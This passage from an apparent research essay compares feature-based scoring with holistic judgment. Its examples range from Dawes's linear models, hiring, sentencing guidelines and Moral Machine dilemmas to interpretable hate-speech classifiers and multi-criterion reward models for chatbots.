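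Dawes states that the argument holds only if a higher value of each feature predicts a higher outcome, whatever the other features are. Features may still affect one another's importance. In one experiment, people estimated the value of ellipses from their size i, eccentricity j and greyness k, and the true value was ij + jk + ik. How much size mattered depended on the other two features, yet the plain sum of the three had a correlation of 0.97 with the true value, compared with 0.84 for the average participant's estimates. Condolences break the condition because their effect reverses between an ordinary thread and a death notice. Dawes's results therefore cover features whose weight varies from case to case, but not those Dancy describes, which can count for a judgment in one case and against it in another.

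### Hiring and admissions

Kuncel and colleagues pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of employees and students. In almost every comparison the experts had all the information the formula used, and in many they had more. The table gives average correlations with the outcome. The first column of results applies if an organisation keeps refining the formula's weights as data comes in, and the second applies if it fits them once and uses them on new people.

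| Outcome | Samples | Formula, refined weights | Formula, weights fitted once | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic success | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The formula's advantage is large for job performance, where its correlation is more than 50% higher, and moderate for grades. Under the stricter assumption, the advantage disappears for advancement and for other academic success. However, the result in the last row depends heavily on one small sample. The experts' figure there comes from 161 students, 38 of them in a sample where faculty ratings did unusually well, with a correlation of 0.74 against 0.54 for the formula. Without that sample, the experts' average would be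 about 0.38.

Even the best of these formulas leaves most of the outcome unexplained. A correlation of 0.44 accounts for 19% of the variation in job performance, and 0.28 accounts for 8%. Dawes met a dean who dismissed a similar comparison by saying, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the dean was assuming the remaining variation could be predicted. Much of a career depends on events after admission that interviewers cannot foresee, such as whether a research group breaks up.

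Dawes also thought the formulas were fairer. He overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her on numbers alone, without an interview. She asked how they could tell what she was like. Dawes's answer was that they couldn't, and that an interview wouldn't have helped. He also pointed out that exceptions harm other applicants, because a committee that admits a low scorer for some special talent turns away a higher scorer whose talents nobody looked into.

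### Scoring first and judging afterwards

Many professionals refuse to give up the final decision. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, designed the mediating assessments protocol as a compromise for them. They described it in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review.

The case for replacing holistic judgment with explicit features grew out of research on job interviews, including an early experiment in the Israeli army. In 1956, Kahneman noticed that interviewers' overall ratings predicted recruits' success poorly, so he had them score six traits separately, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the overall ratings had. But an intuitive rating that interviewers gave after scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it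 with the average predicted performance best.

The protocol applies this order to business decisions. Before looking at a possible acquisition, a board lists a handful of questions that matter, such as likely cost savings or the quality of the management. For each question, a team rates how strongly the evidence supports or undermines the case for the deal, without considering the question's importance or the other ratings. Board members discuss the ratings one by one and hold general comments until all the ratings are on display. They then debate the deal as a whole and vote. Kahneman told the Washington Post, in an interview carried by the NZ Herald, that one of the main purposes was "basically to delay intuition".

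The delay is meant to counter the habit of forming an early impression and interpreting later evidence to fit it. An investor who has just seen an impressive product demonstration is likely to overrate the founders too. Developers therefore have a reason to collect each concept label separately from the others and from the verdict.

The designers advise against fixed weights because executives reject them and because the criteria may interact. This allows for Dancy's reversals, but it gives up the consistency that made Dawes's formulas work. In CBM terms, the protocol has a side channel, since the board has read the whole file and anything in it can affect the vote. An outsider can check the ratings but can't work out the decision from them. The evidence behind the protocol comes mostly from hiring, where dozens of studies have found that structured interviews lead to more accurate decisions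 than unstructured ones. A venture capital firm that adopted the protocol believed its investment decisions had improved, but the designers say measuring the effect will take years.

### When there is no outcome to predict

The main objection to using Meehl's tradition as a guide to normative tasks is that no later event shows whether a comment was demeaning or whether one act was worse than another. Researchers can check predictions of grades and bankruptcies because those outcomes don't depend on what the expert thought. Without such an outcome, nobody can calculate C, so nobody can tell whether a moderator who departs from the usual pattern has noticed something the pattern misses or is just being erratic.

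Some of the outcomes in these studies were overall judgments, so the contrast between formulas and holistic judgment is less sharp than it sounds. Supervisors' ratings were the measure of job performance. In Dawes's study, faculty members gave each graduate student an overall rating, with almost six raters per student on average. These raters knew the students better than the admissions committee did, and the formula predicted their average judgment. A platform could run the same kind of test by comparing how well a formula and a single moderator predict the majority verdict of 20 people. If the formula did better, the platform would have a reason to replace the moderator, but the standard of success would still be holistic judgment.

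Dawes also recommended formulas for cases with no measurable outcome. If people can agree on which features matter and in which direction, they can standardise the features and add them up. His example is a 1974 dispute in Denver over the police department's plan to switch to hollow-point bullets. Each side had been arguing for a bullet and calling ballistics experts in support. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should do. The answers came down to three features: the chance of stopping someone from shooting back, the chance of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these features without being asked which one the city should buy. When the features were weighted equally, the highest-scoring bullet stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them. The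 city council and the other parties accepted it.

The choice of weights had little effect here because the new bullet improved on the old one in every respect, so nobody had to decide how much injury a gain in stopping power was worth. Dawes notes that all but eight bullets were worse overall than some other bullet, and that any weighting would have picked one of those eight. The gain came from separating questions of values from questions of ballistics. A moderation policy could make the same separation, but its hard cases are usually those in which the features conflict.

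When there is no outcome to check judgments against, researchers can still measure whether judges agree. The US National Institutes of Health refused to have reviewers rate grant proposals criterion by criterion, because nobody had compared this method with overall ratings on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, therefore asked people at conventions to rate talks either with one overall score or with a score on each of five criteria. Raters who used the criteria agreed more in four of six sessions, and three of those differences were statistically significant. A second study, of posters, found a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant. The greater agreement may be partly because a total of five scores contains less random error than a single score. That would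 still be useful, but it wouldn't mean that the raters had understood the talks better.

In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (2010), Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues had participants evaluate colleges and job applicants using both overall ratings and separate ratings of individual features. Participants preferred the overall ratings in all three experiments. The researchers suspected one reason was that an overall rating makes it easier to use appealing but illegitimate criteria. Consistent with this, separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant information. They also matched people's choices between pairs of colleges better when there were 10 colleges to judge, but not when there were 60.

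The education researcher Royce Sadler takes the opposite view of grading. He argues that scoring complex work on criteria fixed in advance has little theoretical support and often produces unsound judgments, and that graders should judge the work as a whole first and then explain their judgment. But calling a criterion-based grade unsound requires a better standard to compare it with, and for an essay the obvious candidate is a good grader's overall judgment, which is the method Sadler is defending. Defenders of formulas have the reverse problem, since they need a standard other than the formula to show that overall judgments are worse. The same dispute applies to the rubrics that developers use to score AI answers.

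The best reply to the objection is that treating like cases differently is wrong in itself, whichever verdict is correct. If two identical comments get different decisions because different moderators were on shift, one of the writers has a fair complaint. Disagreement also shows that a moderator has made a mistake, though not which one. If each comment has one right verdict and two moderators disagree on 20 out of 100, they have made at least 20 mistakes between them. Agreement doesn't show that they are right, since both could make the same mistakes, for example by deleting every comment.

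The reply also depends on which cases count as alike. A CBM gives the same decision to any two comments with the same concept values, which an opaque network isn't guaranteed to do. But if "banter" isn't one of the concepts, a friendly insult and a hostile one count as alike, and treating them the same is the fault that people who make this reply object to.

### Sentencing by points

US federal courts have tried this approach on a large scale. Until the 1980s, federal judges could choose almost any sentence within wide legal limits. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime* (Yang, 2013) describes a 1974 study in which judges read identical reports on the same defendants. One defendant would have received three years from one judge and twenty from another. A 1983 Senate report called such differences unfair to offenders and the public unless the offences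 or offenders differed. In 1984 Congress created a commission to write sentencing guidelines, which applied to crimes committed after 1 November 1987.

The federal sentencing guidelines turn a case into two scores. Each type of crime has a base level from 1 to 43, such as 4 for trespass and 32 for kidnapping. The judge adjusts it for listed features such as the use of a gun, the size of the loss or the defendant's acceptance of responsibility. Earlier convictions add points, for example three for each past prison sentence of more than 13 months, and the total puts the defendant in one of six history categories. A table gives a range of months for each combination of level and category. The top of the range exceeds the bottom by six months or 25%, whichever is greater, so one range runs from 10 to 16 months and another from 100 to 125. The Congressional Research Service's *How the Federal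 Sentencing Guidelines Work* likens the procedure to filling out a tax return.

Differences between judges shrank under the guidelines but did not disappear. Yang cites research on 25 cities where courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random. The expected gap between two judges' sentences fell from 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87 to 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. In another study, the judge's identity explained an estimated 2.32% of the variation in sentences before the guidelines and 1.24% under them.

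In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*. Bissonnette explains in *"Consulting" the Federal Sentencing Guidelines After Booker* (2006) that the Court objected to making judges lengthen sentences because of facts that no jury had found and no defendant had admitted. It did not rule that the guidelines listed the wrong features. Two further decisions in 2007 gave judges still more freedom. Yang used records that linked defendants to their judges to compare sentences before and after these rulings. Before *Booker*, a defendant who drew a judge one standard deviation harsher than average got an extra 2.6 months in prison. After the 2007 decisions, the extra time was 5.3 months. The earlier figures are based on a different measure, so these don't show whether judges now differ more than they did in 1986.

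Only part of the increase came from judges. Some laws set a minimum sentence that overrides the guidelines, and prosecutors decide whether to charge a crime that carries one. Excluding the cases with such charges reduced Yang's measures of disparity by almost half. The published version, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime* (2014), reports that prosecutors seem to have based their use of these charges partly on which judge had the case. Critics had long complained that the guidelines shifted power to prosecutors, whose charges determine much of the score. A fixed label predictor has the same weakness, because whoever fills in the concept values gains influence over the decision.

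Critics also objected that the guidelines left judges too little room to consider each offender's circumstances. Two people with the same scores can differ in health, family duties or the reasons for their crimes. Most judges seem to agree. In a 2010 survey, 75% of federal district judges said that the advisory system served the purposes of sentencing best, and only 3% preferred the mandatory one, although judges have an interest in their own discretion. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief*, courts have increasingly relied on the general factors that Congress listed in the sentencing statute, which cover a wider range of information about the defendant.

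The National Law Review's *2025 Update to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2025) describes the official two-step procedure in force since November 2025, in which the judge calculates the range, then weighs all the statutory factors and chooses a sentence. Kahneman and his co-authors recommend a similar order, with scores first and the overall judgment afterwards. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) has also shortened its list of features, reviewing 298 offence characteristics and deleting 26 that courts rarely used. The deletions may matter a great deal to the few defendants they affect.

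Yang found that differences between judges grew once the scores were only advice. Because courts assign cases at random, each judge gets a similar mix of defendants over time, so relevant differences between defendants can't explain why one judge's average sentence is higher than another's. But judges may also have become better at fitting sentences to individual defendants, as supporters of the advisory system believe. Any such improvement can't be measured, because no record exists of the sentence each person deserved.

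## Whether a better list of features reproduces moral verdicts

When a feature-based model and people's overall judgments differ, it is hard to say which is right, but researchers can measure whether the difference disappears as they add features. If the list was merely incomplete, adding the missing features should remove the difference. McDowell's argument suggests that some of it would remain however long the list grows, because the problem is reducing the judgment to a list at all.

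### Choices about driverless cars

The largest test uses the Moral Machine, an online game in which players chose whom a driverless car should hit when it could not avoid hitting someone. Players from more than 200 countries made about 40 million decisions. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, modelled the 15.2 million in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Each dilemma consists of the characters on each side (drawn from 20 types, such as a girl, a doctor, a criminal or a dog), the side the car is heading for, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

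Their readable model gives each side the score

v = Σ uᵢ lᵢ + Σ λₘ fₘ,

where lᵢ is the number of characters of type i on that side and uᵢ is their weight. The value fₘ is 1 if principle m applies to that side and 0 otherwise, and λₘ is the principle's weight. The probability that a player saves the left side is exp(v_left) / (exp(v_left) + exp(v_right)). The researchers call the first sum alone the utilitarian model. Their hybrid model adds two principles, a penalty for a side that the car can save only by swerving and another for pedestrians who cross illegally. In CBM terms, this is a label predictor with perfect concept values, since the game supplies them.

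The obvious way to improve the hybrid is to look at the dilemmas where its predictions are furthest from players' choices. Let f be the true share of people who would save the left side, g the model's prediction and y the share in the data. Then

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²,

where σ² is the noise in the data. Among so many dilemmas, the largest differences mostly reflect that noise. The largest of all came from a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 players apparently killed four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas only 11% to 26% did so, which suggests that the data for this one are faulty.

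The researchers therefore trained a neural network on the same inputs and compared the hybrid with the network's prediction, f̂. The average squared difference is then

average of [(f − g)² + 2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²].

This comparison is more informative than the first if the last two terms add up to less than σ², which happens once the network has enough data to predict well. In an earlier paper on the same game, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), the three researchers found that the network overtook the readable models only above roughly 100,000 decisions. Even with that much data, if the network makes the same mistake as the readable model, the two agree and the comparison doesn't reveal the missing feature.

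The differences between the two models were easier to interpret. In one dilemma from the earlier paper, the car is heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally and could swerve into a cat crossing legally. Among players, 78% saved the woman. The network predicted 80%. The readable model predicted 41%, because its penalties for swerving and illegal crossing outweighed the difference in value it assigned to a woman and a cat. The researchers added a feature that favours humans in any choice between humans and animals, noticed a similar pattern with age, and continued for four rounds.

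| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Two principles only | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | 75.6% |
| Round 1: six contrasts, such as humans against animals and old against young | 76.0% |
| Round 2: further contrasts, such as doctors against other people | 76.4% |
| Round 3: two-way interactions | 76.4% |
| Round 4: three-way interactions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Lookup table | 80.4% |

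The readable model eventually performed as well as the network. An automatic method that began with 1,562 features, most of them interactions between two or three of the original ones, reached only 75.8%, less than the model with the six contrasts. Whether a dilemma sets humans against animals depends on at least twenty inputs at once, so no such interaction can express it, and a person had to recognise the pattern and name it.

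The lookup table's 80.4% is not a fair target, because the table predicts the majority choice in each dilemma from the same choices it is tested on. Suppose three people play a dilemma in which 70% of people would swerve. No model can expect to match more than 70% of new players. But all three players agree 37% of the time, and otherwise two of them do, so their majority matches 79% of their own choices on average (0.37 × 1 + 0.63 × 2/3). The table's score also includes matches to faulty data like the four people and the cats. The models in the other rows had to predict dilemmas that were not in their training data. The real limit may be close to 77%. The network in the earlier paper reached 77.4% on a somewhat different selection of decisions, and *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) reports 77% for a small transformer, the type of network behind language models.

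The design of the game made this success likely. The designers generated every dilemma from a list of attributes, so a complete list existed before anyone built a model, and the hybrid needed only a better rule for combining the attributes. The six contrasts in the first round were also the designers' problem types, which they had not revealed to players. The study is therefore good evidence that people can repair an overly simple label predictor, but it provides little evidence about incomplete lists.

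### Agreeing with verdicts and accepting the reasons

The researchers also found a preference that they could not have identified from accuracy figures alone. Once the model included a preference for humans over animals, it began to make mistakes when the humans were criminals, because players protected criminals much less than other people. The researchers added a feature for these dilemmas and then checked the finding in a preregistered experiment with paid participants. The table shows how many people saved the human instead of a dog when the car was heading for the human.

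| Human is crossing | Criminal, original game | Ordinary man, original game | Criminal, new experiment | Ordinary man, new experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legally | 50% | 81% | 65% | 89% |
| With no signal | 44% | 79% | 68% | 85% |
| Illegally | 37% | 66% | 63% | 81% |

The new participants also protected criminals less, but most of them still saved the criminal in every case. In the original game, most players saved the dog if the criminal was crossing illegally or there was no signal. A model that matched the majority of players in those cases would contradict the majority in the experiment.

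The criminal feature brings the model closer to players' verdicts, but many people would object to a rule that a driverless car should value a criminal's life less. The final model also gives negative weights to men relative to women, large people relative to athletes, and homeless people relative to others. A developer who deletes these features gets a model that agrees with players less often but is arguably better. The neural network presumably reproduces the same preferences, but nobody can find them by reading a list of its features. Dawes's formulas remove inconsistency from people's verdicts, but that would not remove the preference against criminals, which players applied quite consistently.

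In dilemmas without a crossing signal, nobody could tell whether the pedestrians were breaking the law. People treated women and athletes in the car's path as about halfway between legal and illegal crossers, but treated men and large people almost as if they were crossing illegally. The researchers suggest that people interpret the missing signal in favour of whoever they already want to save. If so, labels for a concept such as "at fault" could contain the same bias, and a CBM trained on them would present it as a fact about the pedestrian.

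Together, the features added after the first round, including the one for criminals, raised accuracy by only 0.8 points. They also made the model harder to read, since the final version has about 210 weights. For example, the model favors humans over animals through a separate weight of 1.034, while the basic weights for a man and a dog are nearly equal, at 0.339 and 0.333.

### Choosing between kidney patients

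Studies of kidney allocation also give people a fixed list of features. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) fitted a separate model to each person's choices, with 15 people in one study and 40 in another. Each choice was between two patients described by four or five features, such as the number of dependants and the years of life a transplant would add. Simple weighted sums predicted 90% of choices in the first study and 89% in the second, compared with 89% and 86% for neural networks. A model with a readable rule for each feature reached 90% in both.

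The readable rules could also show how a person decided. For one participant, added years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependants, which is a small example of the holism Dancy describes. A weighted sum cannot express this condition, but it still predicted 76% of that person's choices, compared with 78% for the model that could express it.

These patients had no features beyond those on the list. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about similar choices. Six expressed doubts about their decisions, and some said they might decide differently if they knew more about the patients. Four changed their opinions during the interview. A list can therefore cover every feature of the patients in an experiment and still omit things people would want to know before deciding about a real patient.

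### Stories about breaking rules

Real dilemmas and comments usually come as text, so a concept encoder has to extract the features. In a workshop abstract, *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, Kwon, Levine and Tenenbaum (2023) used a language model to extract morally relevant features from short stories, then passed those features to a simple model of human judgment. They reported an F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, 20 points above the previous best.

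The gain looks less impressive in the full paper (Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine, 2024). The test has 148 stories in which someone breaks a rule against jumping a queue, damaging a neighbour's property or cannonballing into a pool. The error in the table is the average difference between the predicted and actual share of people who found the act acceptable.

| Method | F1 | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
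| Previous best, an older language model with prompts based on moral psychology | 64.5 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 asked for a verdict | 83.2 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 chooses the features and gives their values | 83.6 | 0.10 |
| Psychologists choose the features, GPT-4 gives their values | 84.3 | 0.10 |
| Psychologists choose the features, people give their values | 88.3 | 0.08 |

Nearly all of the 20 points came from using a newer language model. GPT-4 scored 83.2 without a list of features, and the best list that used GPT-4's values added about one point, less than the variation between differently worded prompts. The features greatly reduced the error in predicted shares, but some of that improvement probably comes from fitting, because the researchers fitted the feature models to people's judgments and did not do this for GPT-4 alone.

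The list itself doesn't seem to have been the weak point. GPT-4's own choice of features did almost as well as the psychologists', and replacing GPT-4's feature values with people's added four points. One reason is that GPT-4 was sometimes too accurate. In the property stories, a stranger offers a man called Hank money to damage his neighbour's house, and the model estimates the share of people who find it acceptable for Hank to agree as

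1 / (1 + exp(−γ(offer − β × cost))),

where cost is the price of undoing the damage, and γ and β are fitted to people's answers. If β were 2, half of people would accept the act when the offer was twice the cost. GPT-4 estimated the costs well, while people often overestimated them, and the better estimates made the predicted verdicts worse. A person who corrected an overestimated cost would therefore move the model away from people's verdicts, although perhaps towards a better-informed one.

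Kwon and colleagues also tested stories about whether a villager may use a powerful new fishing hook. One person using the hook does little harm, but the fish die out if too many people use it. GPT-4 alone judged half of these cases correctly. It judged all of them correctly when the researchers had it estimate the consequences and put the estimates into a mathematical model that compares what happens if nobody uses the hook with what happens if everyone who wants to use it does. The right features and rule can help a language model, at least one as old as GPT-4, but each kind of story needed its own list of features. The researchers say that such mathematical models don't exist for most moral questions, and that nobody knows how to select the right one automatically for a new case.

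*Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) covered more varied cases, with 300 one-sentence scenarios about killing, lying, stealing and illegal protest. About 17 people judged each scenario, answering "blame", "neutral" or "support". A language model listed features such as "late at night", and a readable model used them to predict the most common answer. The readable model was right about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for language models asked directly. Guessing among the three answers would be right about 33% of the time, so this comparison is a weak test. The study did not include an opaque model trained on the same answers, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by relying on features.

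The researchers' worked example also contains a doubtful feature. In it, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. The extracted features include "armed attacker", although the scenario mentions no attack and no weapon held by the stranger. The model still predicts the right group of verdicts, but anyone who relied on the features to understand why people support the farmer would be misled.

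### Adjectives for hate speech

The hate speech model of Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues allows a more direct comparison with opaque networks. Each adjective's score is the probability that a language model answers "yes" when asked whether the adjective describes the text. These scores form a vector v. A small network then computes

z = sigmoid(Wv) × v,

where W is a table of learned weights and the multiplication is done separately for each adjective. The sigmoid function gives a number between 0 and 1, so the model can reduce the influence of "mocking", for instance, when "amused" is also high. A final layer predicts the label from z.

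Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues tested the model on five datasets. The table gives the macro-F1, the average F1 over the categories, on a scale from 0 to 1. The middle column shows results with text embeddings added, which are the numbers an opaque transformer uses to represent the whole text. These embeddings are a side channel because they need not correspond to any adjective.

| Task | Adjectives only | Adjectives and text embeddings | Large opaque transformer |
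| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive German posts | 0.781 | 0.768 | 0.786 |
| Open or hidden trolling | 0.693 | 0.685 | 0.680 |
| Hate, replies against hate, or neutral (Reddit) | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.572 |
| Seven kinds of reply to hate speech | 0.630 | 0.714 | 0.746 |
| Replies against hate or other comments (YouTube) | 0.739 | 0.763 | 0.781 |
| Average | 0.685 | 0.696 | 0.713 |

On average, the adjectives score 2.8 points lower than the large transformer. Adding the embeddings recovers 1.1 of those points. The larger gain of 1.8% in the paper's abstract matches the difference between the combined model and a smaller transformer used alone, so it measures what the adjectives add to the embeddings.

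The average combines very different results across tasks. The embeddings help a lot in sorting replies into seven kinds, including factual replies, jokes and questions, and help a little on YouTube comments, but they make the other three results worse. Adjectives describe tone and attitude, which may not reveal whether someone is asking a question. In a small survey, 15 of the researchers' colleagues judged 62% of the model's top adjectives relevant for factual replies, but only 25% for questions. The list seems poor, and a developer could probably improve it by adding a concept such as "asks a question". More adjectives probably wouldn't help, since performance on new texts levelled off at around 100 adjectives for the German posts and the YouTube comments.

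The small loss on the other tasks is encouraging for CBMs, but some of the adjectives are almost verdicts themselves. When the researchers shuffled the values for "insulting" among the German posts, the score fell by 0.037, while shuffling a typical adjective changed it by about 0.001. The task was to detect offensive posts, and calling a post insulting is almost the same as calling it offensive. The model also uses exact probabilities, so some of its accuracy could come from leakage. Rounding the probabilities to yes or no, as Skirzyński and colleagues did with their robots, would show how much of the accuracy does.

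The comparison with the large transformer may also understate the loss. After seeing five labelled examples, GPT-4o, an opaque language model, scored 0.854 on the German posts, 7 points more than the adjectives. The researchers suspect that it had seen this dataset in training. GPT-4o did worse than the adjectives on three of the other four tasks.

The adjective scores can mislead a moderator even when the label is correct. In one Reddit exchange, the comment to be judged was a single crude insult, correctly labeled as hate speech, but its top adjectives included "sexist" and "gender discriminatory", which described the message it was replying to. A moderator who relied on the adjectives would accuse the writer of something the other person had said.

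### Everyday dilemmas

Everyday dilemmas are harder than any of these tests because the relevant features are mixed in with everything else that happened. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can find them. On short published vignettes with little irrelevant detail, people judged four of six models better than a member of the public at identifying what mattered morally. The researchers then wrote new scenarios that buried the important facts among irrelevant ones, and several models did significantly worse than people. Those models are well over a year old, and current ones may do better. Still, the result shows that a test can make feature extraction look easy by leaving out most of the irrelevant detail.

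A harder test could use the collection described in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), which has 32,000 dilemmas from an online community and 625,000 judgments from its members. Most dilemmas in that community involve more than one topic, and people often disagree about them.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a strict CBM, a leaky one and an opaque model on such dilemmas, so nobody yet knows how many everyday verdicts a good list would lose. Such a study would need to train all three on the same judgments and test them on kinds of dilemma that the list's writers had not seen. If the strict model did worse, the researchers could add features where it differed from the opaque one, as Agrawal and colleagues did. If the only problem was a poor list, each new set of dilemmas should require fewer additions than the last.

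## Whether scoring by criteria matches overall preference

A rough version of that comparison exists for answers written by AI systems. Developers improve a chatbot with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores its answers, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. To build a reward model, developers usually show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a score r so that the probability of people preferring answer y to answer y′ is

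1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y))),

where x is the prompt. This is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred. The people who choose are giving a holistic judgment, and the score they train doesn't record why one answer won.

A reward model can instead score helpfulness, correctness and other criteria separately and combine the scores, which makes it a kind of CBM. This would help developers because many reward models favour long answers regardless of quality, so chatbots trained on them learn to pad. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, imagine a high score that is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length. A developer who could see that split would know to fix the bias towards length.

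### Weights that depend on the prompt

ArmoRM starts from an ordinary reward model with eight billion parameters and leaves it unchanged. A linear layer, trained on eight datasets of rated answers, turns that model's internal values into 19 ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second, small network, called the gate, reads only the prompt and outputs 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is the weighted sum of the ratings.

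Suppose there are only two criteria, helpfulness and safety. Answer A scores 0.9 and 0.3 on them, and answer B scores 0.5 and 0.9. For a mathematics question, the gate might assign weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so A wins 0.84 to 0.54. For a question about dangerous chemicals, it might assign weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so B wins 0.82 to 0.42.

Most of the 19 ratings rise with length, so the researchers subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each. They choose the multiple so that the corrected rating is uncorrelated with verbosity across a reference dataset. This removes the bias, but also any credit longer answers received for being more complete.

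The gate assigns the same weights to both answers to a prompt, so an auditor can calculate exactly how much each criterion contributed to the difference between them, but can't see why the gate assigned those weights. Because the weights are never negative, a criterion can matter more for some prompts than others, but a higher rating can't count against an answer, except through the correction for length. If a joke improves a wedding toast but ruins a letter of condolence, it would have to raise the helpfulness rating of the toast and lower that of the letter, and those ratings are computed in the part of the model that nobody can read.

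ArmoRM got 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two answers higher. The opaque reward model that supplied its internal values got 83.6. ArmoRM was 2.5 points worse on easy chat questions, but more than 10 points better on hard ones and on reasoning. The result shows that a model can pass its judgments through 19 ratings and still do well on this test. It doesn't show that criteria work better than a single score, because ArmoRM had also learned from a large amount of additional data. Some of its success could also come from leakage, since the ratings are exact numbers read off a model already trained on overall preferences.

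Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, raise related concerns about ArmoRM. They point out that some of its criteria repeat one another, that labels for different criteria come from different datasets, and that nobody tested the accuracy of the individual ratings. Like ArmoRM, their Concept Bottleneck Reward Model multiplies concept values by weights that depend on the prompt, but it has ten concepts, all labelled in the same way. A labeller sees two answers and says which is better on one concept, such as coherence.

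Ten concepts mean ten extra questions for every pair of answers, so the researchers looked for a way to buy only the most useful labels. Their best method estimates how much a label would teach the model. Training leaves some uncertainty about the model's parameters, so there are many plausible versions of it, each with its own prediction of the label. The expected information gain is

H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction),

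where H is uncertainty in bits. If two versions both put the chance that the first answer is more coherent at 50%, the gain is 0. The pair is probably a toss-up, and asking about it would teach the model nothing. If one version says 95% and the other 5%, the average is again 50%, but the gain is 0.71 bits because the label would show which version is wrong.

Choosing labels this way raised concept accuracy faster than choosing them at random. Simply picking the concepts with the most uncertain predictions made little difference. The accuracy of predicted preferences was about the same with every method. These results only compare ways of choosing labels, so they don't measure how much accuracy the bottleneck loses compared with an opaque reward model.

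The experiment also involved little human judgment. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and the dataset, UltraFeedback, does not rely on human preference labels. When the researchers used internal values from newer language models, which had probably seen this dataset in training, adding concept labels did not improve the results. They suspect those values already contained the information in the labels.

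A third design uses no concept labels. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) insert a sparse autoencoder halfway through a language model and compute the reward as a weighted sum of its features. Their larger model has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one answer. GPT-4o then describes each feature from examples of text that activates it. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy. Developers can change a feature's weight, which shifts the rewards only for answers where that feature is active. But people did not choose these features, and "this answer contains calculations" is a strange reason to call an answer good.

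### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

A fair comparison of criterion scores with overall preferences requires both for the same answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both at NVIDIA for *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators first rated each of two answers on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said which answer was better and by how much, and explained why. The researchers trained reward models on different parts of the data, starting each from the same 70-billion-parameter language model.

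| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
| --- | --- |
| All five ratings | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness rating only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
| Preferences, with stronger ones counting more | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then preferences with stronger ones counting more | 93.7 |

A further adjustment to the last model raised it to 94.1. (These scores leave out one group of tasks that ArmoRM's score included.)

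The differences are small. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so chance could move a score of 93 by about half a point. The table gives no good reason to think either ratings or preferences are better, though using both seems to help. Asking annotators for five ratings instead of one made little difference to accuracy. But the helpfulness rating is close to an overall verdict, and the other four may add little once a model has learned it. Two of them, complexity and verbosity, also break Dawes's condition that more of a feature should always be better or always be worse.

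Helpfulness ratings mostly matched overall preferences. The difference between two answers' ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference between them. But when both answers had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to record that one fairly good answer is slightly better than another, and this would be true even if everyone judged answers as a whole.

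Before training, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also dropped a tenth of the pairs because annotators disagreed too widely, and another 22% because the average preference was zero. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The comparison is therefore strongest for pairs in which one answer is clearly better, where ratings and preferences are least likely to differ.

Training on people's written explanations did not help the model reproduce their choices. A model trained to write an explanation before naming the better answer scored 88.1, while one trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0.

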